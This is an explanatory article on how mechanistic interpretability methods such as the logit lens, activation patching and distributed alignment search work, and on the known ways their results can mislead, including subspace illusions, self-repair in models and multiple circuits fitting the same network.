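# How reliable the logit lens, activation patching and related interpretability methods are, and how they are tested

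## What the logit lens and activation patching measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a neural network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) to try to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Developers train large language models instead of writing them line by line, so there is no source code to consult, and the activations come without labels. Two of the most used tools for interpreting them are the logit lens, which turns activations from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes.

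The logit lens and activation patching date from 2020 and are still used. *PatchLens* (2026) adapts techniques like these for people outside the field, and *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies patching to Gemma-4-E4B-it and a DeepSeek model. How far to trust the results depends first on what the two methods measure, which is narrower than phrases like "what the model thinks at layer 10" or "where the model stores the fact" suggest.

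### The parts of a transformer

The models studied here are transformers, which take text as a sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019 used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

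The model first looks up a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then brings over some of the information from those positions. The second part is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small conventional network that processes each position separately.

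Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the update at token $i$ and layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

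where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the combined output of the attention heads and $m$ the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model rescales the vector (the final normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which yields one logit per vocabulary entry. So the vector that reaches the unembedding is the original token vector plus everything that every layer added on the way. Both tools lean on this.

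### The logit lens

In an ordinary run the model unembeds only the last layer. The logit lens does the same thing early:

1. Run the model on some text and save the residual stream at a chosen layer and token.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to the saved vector.
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix to get one logit per vocabulary entry.
4. Apply softmax and look at the top-ranked tokens.

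As a formula,

$$\text{lens}\left(h_i^{(l)}\right) = W_U \cdot \text{Norm}\left(h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

Repeating this at every layer gives a series of predictions that usually gets closer to the model's final output. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often give nonsense, slightly later layers give words of the right general kind, and a decent guess tends to appear well before the last layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the idea in 2020, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The method spread easily because it needs no training and little code.

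The logit lens computes exactly the output the model would give with all the layers after layer $l$ deleted. Interpreting this output as "what the model predicts at layer $l$" assumes that the intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one. For example, a direction in the residual stream that the unembedding maps to "Mary" must also represent "Mary" at layer 6.

The additive structure makes this plausible. If layer 6 adds something in the "Mary" direction, that contribution stays in the sum and raises the final logit for "Mary", unless a later layer cancels it. But the training loss is computed only from the final output, so the middle layers don't have to keep their information in a form that the unembedding can decode.

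The logit lens can miss information that later layers will use. Suppose the residual stream has just three numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "Mary" and the second as the score for "John", and ignores the third. At layer 6 the stream is (1, 1, 4). A later MLP responds to a large third number by adding 3 to the first. The lens at layer 6 shows a tie between the two names, although the third number, which will decide between them, is already present. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings and unembeddings of real models mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass other information along. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote, so a word that the lens shows at layer 6 may be gone by layer 9.

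*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families, and that even where it seems to work, the representation of features may change from layer to layer. To address this, the paper proposes the tuned lens, which fits a correction for each layer and applies it before unembedding.

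### Activation patching

Even if the coordinates match and the lens finds "Mary" at layer 6, later parts of the model may not use that information. Researchers had already run into this difference between correlation and cause with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, objected that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without the model using it. The logit lens uses the model's own unembedding instead of a trained classifier, but it also reads activations without changing them. To find out whether an activation matters, one has to change it and see how the output responds.

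The standard test case is a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version, prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 such prompts the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on IOI at only about 80%, presumably because it counts success more strictly than by comparing the two names.)

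Patching needs a second prompt that differs in just the respect under study. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make one by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Length and grammar stay the same, so every position in one prompt lines up with a position in the other. The procedure is then:

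1. Clean run. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run. Run it on the altered prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run. Run it on the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation, for instance the output of a single attention head, with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes with the new value.
4. Compare the output of the patched run with the other two.
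5. Repeat for every component of interest. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a sweep over them takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts.

On large models the last step gets expensive, and people often substitute attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate.

The usual yardstick for step 4 is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that results are comparable across prompts:

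$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an invented example, the clean run has a logit difference of 3.0, the corrupted run has −1.0, and the corrupted run with one head patched has 1.0. The patch raised the difference by 2.0, and the gap between the corrupted and clean runs is 4.0, so the recovery is 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Recovery is negative when a patch pushes the model further toward the wrong name.

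*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two main reasons for measuring a difference of logits rather than the probability of "Mary", even though the probability is easier to explain. First, the difference ignores any component that raises the logits of both names equally, such as one that only detects that a name should come next. Second, components add to the residual stream, and so roughly to the logits, whereas their effect on a probability depends heavily on its starting value. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

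One weakness of the logit difference is that it rises whether the logit for "Mary" goes up or the logit for "John" goes down. In the invented example, a patch that only removed the model's preference, leaving the two logits equal, would bring the difference from −1.0 to 0 and score a recovery of 0.25 without carrying any information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual logits as well.

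The choice of the second prompt also affects what a patch can detect, because patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to which politician is named. It won't find the components that recognize a political leader or determine that the answer is a country, because these do the same thing in both runs, so they can score zero even if they are essential to the behaviour.

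The results also depend on the direction of patching. The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, puts clean activations into a corrupted run and finds activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, puts corrupted activations into a clean run and finds activations that are necessary to maintain it. The two can give different results for the same component. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that fires only if both A and B fire. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, so A looks irrelevant. Noising A breaks the behaviour, so A looks important. If C needs only one of the two, the results flip. Restoring A is then enough, while corrupting A has no effect because B still activates C. A researcher who runs one direction and reports "the important components" is in effect assuming whether the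 model needs all of those components or just one.

### Where patching came from

Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis, partly because several groups developed it for different purposes.

Vig and colleagues took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a treatment has its effect. In their illustration, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the outcome. The analysis estimates how much of the drug's total effect goes through the aspirin. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin. They used the method to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man"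 in place of "nurse", the ratio rises to about 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes for "man", and see how far the ratio moves. They did the same with attention heads and found the effect concentrated in a few of them. In GPT-2 small, on one set of bias sentences, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. A large part of the method's appeal is that researchers can rerun the same sentence under any intervention, whereas medical researchers can't both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

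Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, started from a hypothesis instead. They wrote a small algorithm for judging whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. It finds the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". They then tested whether a vector in BERT, an earlier Google transformer, served as the algorithm's intermediate variable. If it did, swapping that vector between two inputs should change BERT's answer exactly as swapping the variable changes the algorithm's. They ran about 7 million swaps at one location, one for every pair of the 2,678 examples in their dataset. The match held on four subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, but the subsets are a small part of the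 data, and they claimed only that the model "at least partially" embeds the algorithm.

Meng and colleagues made the technique famous by using it to study where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They took prompts such as one placing the Space Needle in downtown Seattle and corrupted them by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, without using a second prompt. Then they restored one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they tested the layer's MLP and attention parts separately, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, while attention at that token reached only 1.6. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject. This storage claim is an explanation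 of the 8.7-point measurement, and either could be wrong while the other is right. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that patching activations shows where information becomes causally effective during a run but leaves open which weights are its source.

### From patches to a circuit

A sweep of patches gives a table of scores. To explain how a model produces a behaviour, researchers assemble the high-scoring components and their connections into a circuit, a part of the network that is supposed to carry out that behaviour. The best-known example is the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which many later tests use.

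Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Their main tool was path patching, a refinement of activation patching that replaces what a component sends along chosen routes and leaves its other effects unchanged. They ran the model on IOI prompts and patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names (the noising direction), so a patch that lowered the logit difference had removed something the task needed. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they named Name Mover Heads, had a large direct effect on the output. These heads mostly attend to the indirect object, "Mary" in the example. To check that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, they passed the early residual stream at each name through the head's weights and then through the unembedding, which applies the logit lens to a single head. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared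 with less than 20% for an average head.

Next they looked for what makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and found four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). Patching these heads shifted the Name Movers' attention toward "John". Tracing back one more step, they found heads that are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. In this account, some heads detect the repeated name, others carry that information to the end of the prompt and steer attention away from the name, and the last group copies the remaining name.

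The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and finding it took more than a single sweep. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, using the swapped-name prompt and the logit difference, they detected only one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection, which means the result depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

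The most common check on the result is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced every attention head outside the circuit with its average activation over the sentences with three unrelated names, so those heads no longer carried information about which name was which. They left the MLPs untouched. The full model's mean logit difference on the task was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.

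Wang and colleagues showed that faithfulness alone isn't enough to support a proposed circuit. They built a cruder circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads, and it scored better on faithfulness, with a gap of only 0.1. Some of the omitted heads do little until others fail. When the experimenters knocked out all the Name Movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they called Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which the same heads are removed from the circuit and from the full model, and the two scores should fall together. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when a search program picked the sets to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, and Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit had failed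 this hardest test. A third criterion, minimality, requires each head to contribute something. Every head passed, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

### Testing a tool and testing an explanation

Three questions are easy to run together here, and much of the confusion about whether these methods "work" comes from doing so.

The first is reliability, which is whether a tool gives the same result when researchers vary something that shouldn't matter. For example, two researchers might draw different sets of 500 IOI sentences, or one might corrupt the prompt with noise and the other with a swapped name. If the tool is reliable, they should find the same heads. Rerunning the same code on the same prompt doesn't test this, because both tools are plain arithmetic and will return the same number.

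A tool is valid if it measures what people say it measures. The logit lens always measures the output of a truncated model, but it is valid as a measure of the model's intermediate prediction only if the two are the same. Similarly, reading a recovery of 0.5 as a measure of information is valid only if the head carries half of the relevant information. A tool can be perfectly reliable without being valid, like the lens in the three-number example above, which would show a tie every time.

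The last question is whether a particular explanation is true, such as the claim that GPT-2 small solves IOI by suppressing the repeated name. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality all test this for a single circuit. If the circuit fails, the cause may be patching, the choice of which heads to include, or the one-sentence description of what those heads do. An explanation can also be wrong when no tool was involved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an account of the IOI circuit by GPT-5 in which the S-Inhibition Heads suppress the logit of the subject's name. The account names the right class of heads but gets the mechanism wrong, since Wang and colleagues found that these heads affect where the Name Movers attend.

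It is just as hard to tell what a successful test shows about the method. If one circuit passes, the next circuit found with the same method could still be wrong. The usual checks are also not independent of the method. To measure faithfulness, researchers overwrite activations and look at the logit difference, as they do in activation patching. If overwriting activations systematically distorts the model, the discovery and the check can share the error.

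Wang and colleagues ran one test that avoids this. It changed only the text, not the activations. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is decent evidence for the explanation, although, as they point out, someone could have thought of those sentences without knowing anything about the circuit.

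## Ways activation patching can mislead even when done correctly

Activation patching can mislead even when the code is correct, the prompts are well matched and the measured effect is real, because the conclusion people naturally draw from the effect doesn't always follow. Several of the known cases came from theory. Researchers built a network small enough to understand completely, showed that patching gives a false impression of it, and then looked for the same problem in a language model.

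### A direction that only seems to carry a feature

The patches described so far replace the whole output of a head or an MLP. This is coarse, since one component usually handles many pieces of information at once. A good deal of evidence suggests that models represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which needn't line up with any single neuron. Researchers therefore also patch along one direction. They take a source activation $s$ and a base activation $b$, and move $b$ along a direction $d$ (a vector of length 1) until it has the same component along $d$ as the source:

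$$b_{\text{patched}} = b + (s \cdot d - b \cdot d)\, d$$

Everything at right angles to $d$ stays as it was. Many researchers find $d$ with distributed alignment search (DAS; Geiger et al., 2023), which adjusts $d$ by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model behave as if the feature had changed.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass this test even if the model never uses it. For example, suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, u and v. Coordinate u is 1 or −1 depending on the feature, but nothing later in the network uses it. Changing v would change the output, but v is 0 on every input. The component therefore contributes nothing to the behaviour.

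With a source at (1, 0), a base at (−1, 0) and the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the source's component along the diagonal is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base. The result is (0, 1), and v is now switched on.

| Patch into the base (−1, 0) | Result | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Along u only | (1, 0) | None, because nothing reads u |
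| Along v only | (−1, 0) | None, because v is 0 in both |
| Both coordinates, i.e. the whole component | (1, 0) | None |
| Along the diagonal | (0, 1) | The output changes |

The diagonal varies because of u and affects the output because of v, although u and v are unrelated in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues call u causally disconnected and v dormant. The diagonal also passes some obvious checks that a genuine feature direction would pass. A patch the other way, from (−1, 0) into (1, 0), sets v to −1, so the output moves in the opposite direction. A patch between two inputs with the same feature value does nothing. The diagonal differs from a genuine feature direction in that no input produces the activation (0, 1), and patching the whole component, which inserts a vector that really occurred, has no effect.

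MLP layers have room for many such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations and compresses them into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything downstream.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the IOI task. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, the S-Inhibition Heads mainly pass on whether the name to avoid came first or second in the sentence, and the Name Movers use this signal. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search that MLP for a direction carrying the position signal, patching between sentences that open "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and "Then, John and Mary went to the store". They repeated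 this in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's logit advantage over the wrong name. At 100%, the average advantage is zero, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
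| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, yet one direction inside it cut the logit difference nearly in half. Most of that effect vanished once they removed the part of the direction that provably can't influence the output. In the residual stream, all three figures are close together, as one would expect from a direction that the model does use. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so there they removed the part that the Name Movers' queries ignore.)

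Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the researchers tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, which had an even stronger effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP had learned to encode the position of the names.

The pattern was stronger for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. A direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. This bears on the proposal by Meng and colleagues that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. They also built ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing the output weights of one MLP. Hase and colleagues later found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored. Makelov and colleagues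 offer an explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction, which stops working without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant route through an MLP that had no role in recalling the fact, so its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

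In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, call these results discoveries about how networks represent information. Their main argument concerns a toy network from the original paper. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal, but as in the two-dimensional example, patching along a direction that leaves that value unchanged can still change the output. Patching from an input of 5 into a run on 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives hidden values (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5.

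Wu and colleagues then applied the test for illusions to the good direction, (0, 0, 1). The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the effect survives. Part of the good direction is disconnected, because raising the third value by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the direction shrinks to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect survives. By this test, the direction that plainly carries the signal is also an illusion.

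However, the output of 1.8 comes from using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it to length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching along the line that the vector spans, which means rescaling it. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make matters worse, but working it through gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, with the same output. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same line. This toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the network's labels are artificial, since rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer turns the "illusory" direction into the faithful one.

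The reply's criticism of the experiments is stronger. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues, who report about 85% in their own work on the Alpaca model, interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage cut in the logit difference can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the model's behaviour is unchanged. That warning is fair in general, but the average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, so halving the logit difference is a large shift. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components often share a signal, so three components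 with effects of this size would flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues object that the original factual recall experiment trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may do nothing more general than return the source's answer. They would not endorse this use of DAS.

The two groups hardly disagree about the numbers. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on IOI, it changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the MLP. Geiger is listed as an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

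Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about what would count as the model's real mechanism. The two-dimensional example can also be described as a component carrying two active signals, one along each diagonal, that always cancel. Patching then changes one signal but not the other, so the output changes. This description is mathematically consistent, but Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many MLPs, including ones with random weights. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported examples as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. The choice between the two descriptions may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model, but it determines whether the layer 8 MLP counts as taking part in IOI.

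### Models that compensate for damage

In the subspace illusion, an idle component looks important. Self-repair causes the opposite error. When a patch disables a component, later ones may compensate, making it look idle.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this by comparing the logit lens with activation patching. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. First they applied the logit lens to each layer's output to see how much the layer adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that output with its values from 15 other prompts and measured how far the same logit fell.

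The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because replacing a layer's output removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on the output. But for most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. Outside the late layers, the two measures of importance were also poorly correlated.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues disabled one layer and applied the logit lens to all the others again. In their examples, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the same answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many of the MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the disabled layer stopped raising it. The compensation is only partial, since the logit still falls on average. The model developed these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique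 that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for them.

Some compensation occurs without a backup component. The final normalization divides the residual stream by its overall size, so removing a large contribution can scale up everything that remains.

The error can be large. For example, knocking out all the Name Movers caused only a 5% loss. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that self-repair is imperfect and noisy, so multiplying a patching score by a fixed factor won't recover the component's true contribution.

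A backup component turns part of the circuit into an OR, because the behaviour persists as long as either component works. This is one reason the direction of patching matters so much. The table gives Heimersheim and Nanda's AND and OR cases for a component A and adds a harder case.

| The behaviour requires | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | It returns | It breaks |
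| A and B | No change | It breaks |
| A or B | It returns | No change |
| B, and also A or C | No change | No change |

Patching in both directions distinguishes the first three rows. In the last row, A scores zero both ways, as a component with no role would. Restoring A doesn't help because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A does no harm because C is still there. But the behaviour fails if A and C are both corrupted, so a researcher has to patch them together to see that either matters. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so an exhaustive search takes a lot of compute even for a model of that size. A sweep over single heads can therefore miss part of a circuit even when run carefully.

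### Many explanations that fit the same network

More than one circuit may reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine a single set of parameter values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable in the same sense.

They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They then used the two approaches that researchers apply to larger models.

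One way to explain a network's behaviour is to first find a circuit that reproduces it and then work out what the circuit's parts do. Méloux and colleagues ran every sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each one, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such labellings on average, which gives 45,543 explanations in total.

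The other route starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT. Many algorithms compute XOR. For instance, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms and found both in the same network, with 159 different ways of matching their variables to neurons. Every match had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Since each swap is an activation patch, patching could not show which of the two algorithms the network uses.

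Wider networks had more rival explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers.

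These totals probably overstate the real disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. A perfect circuit also stays perfect when a connection that makes no difference is added, so many of the 45,543 are likely to be similar to one another. Preferring the smallest circuit would shorten the list, but in their experiments it still left more than one candidate. They also question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more node.

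It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models, which learn a vast number of tasks at once and so may have less room for multiple valid circuits. As a step in that direction, Méloux and colleagues tested a larger MLP trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

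Whether having multiple explanations is a problem depends on what they are for. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model might likewise accept two explanations. But it is a problem for a researcher who reports one of them as what the model does, because a perfect score gives no reason to prefer that explanation to others that score equally well.

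### Matching any algorithm to a random network

The number of rival explanations also depends on which mappings researchers allow between activations and an algorithm's variables. DAS can only rotate the space of activations, so it only finds variables that lie along a direction or in a linear subspace. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these swap tests, has no such restriction, and there is evidence that models encode some features non-linearly.

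Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without the restriction, a sufficiently complicated map can make any algorithm for a task perfectly match any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output, that the network has enough neurons to mirror the algorithm's structure, and that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.

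Roughly, if every activation identifies its input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can return an activation that produces the required output. Because the map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, a perfect score provides almost no information about the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that one can learn such maps in practice. They used the IOI task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second to appear, and their map was an invertible neural network. The match reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, although neither can do the task.

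One response is to allow only linear maps. With these, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose over training at roughly the same rate as the model's own skill at IOI, and was nearly perfect only at the end. This is much closer to how a measure of the model's mechanism should behave. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction appealing but say they can't justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. Allowing only linear maps also assumes that the model encodes the feature linearly, which is worth stating alongside the result.

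Another response is to require the map to work on new cases, but the strength of this check depends on how much they differ from the training cases. The non-linear maps did well on held-out sentences of the usual kind but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The random-model result therefore shows that the swap test is uninformative only when the map can memorize and the new cases are close to the old ones.

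Both restrictions rule out many false matches, but neither would have ruled out the subspace illusion. The direction Makelov and colleagues found in the layer 8 MLP was linear, and they measured its effect on new names and new templates. Other comparisons revealed the illusion, such as patching the whole MLP and removing the disconnected part of the direction.

### How common these errors might be

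A single counterexample proves that a method can fail but gives little evidence of how often it fails in published work. Attempts to work out how common such failures are rely more on argument than on counting cases.

Makelov and colleagues give the most explicit argument that illusory directions are common. Suppose one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later component reads it. An MLP between them receives the feature even if it doesn't use it, so some combination of its hidden activations that has no effect on its output will probably track the feature. The MLP's output weights can also produce any vector in the residual stream, including one that would affect the later component. Adding the direction that tracks the feature to the direction that produces this vector gives an illusory direction. If this is right, nearly every MLP between two communicating components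 contains an illusory direction, and most circuits include such MLPs.

The argument is about how often illusory directions exist, but the chance that researchers mistake one for a mechanism also depends on where they search and what else they check. Patching whole components avoids this error. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every update to a position has to pass through it.

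The other results have similar gaps. Méloux and colleagues counted explanations exhaustively only in networks with at most ten hidden neurons. The perfect match to random models came from nonlinear maps, while most studies of causal abstraction use linear ones. Researchers did observe self-repair in real language models, but McGrath and colleagues studied only one model on one kind of prompt. Estimating an error rate would require many patching results for which the right answer is already known, and this work doesn't provide them.

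## How close the cheap readings come to what they estimate

Researchers have no known account of what happens inside a language model to check their tools against, but they can directly compute some of the quantities that the faster tools estimate. Attribution patching estimates the result of an exact patch, so researchers can run the exact patch and compare the two results. The logit lens is harder to check because people use it to see both which prediction is forming at a layer and what information the layer holds. Researchers can compare the prediction with the model's final output, and they have checked the information using interventions and using prompts whose intermediate steps they know in advance.

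### The logit lens against the final output

At the last layer, the logit lens returns the model's own output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes, so it is right by definition. At earlier layers, some disagreement with the final output is normal because the model hasn't finished computing. If the lens shows "the" at layer 5 and the model eventually outputs "Mary", the lens may still accurately show the model's intermediate prediction.

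*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) avoids this problem by comparing each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the final output, over a large sample of text. A prediction that is still forming can be wrong about any particular word, but such predictions shouldn't consistently err in the same direction, because the model could correct for that in advance. If the lens shows a prediction gradually taking shape, the two averages should therefore agree.

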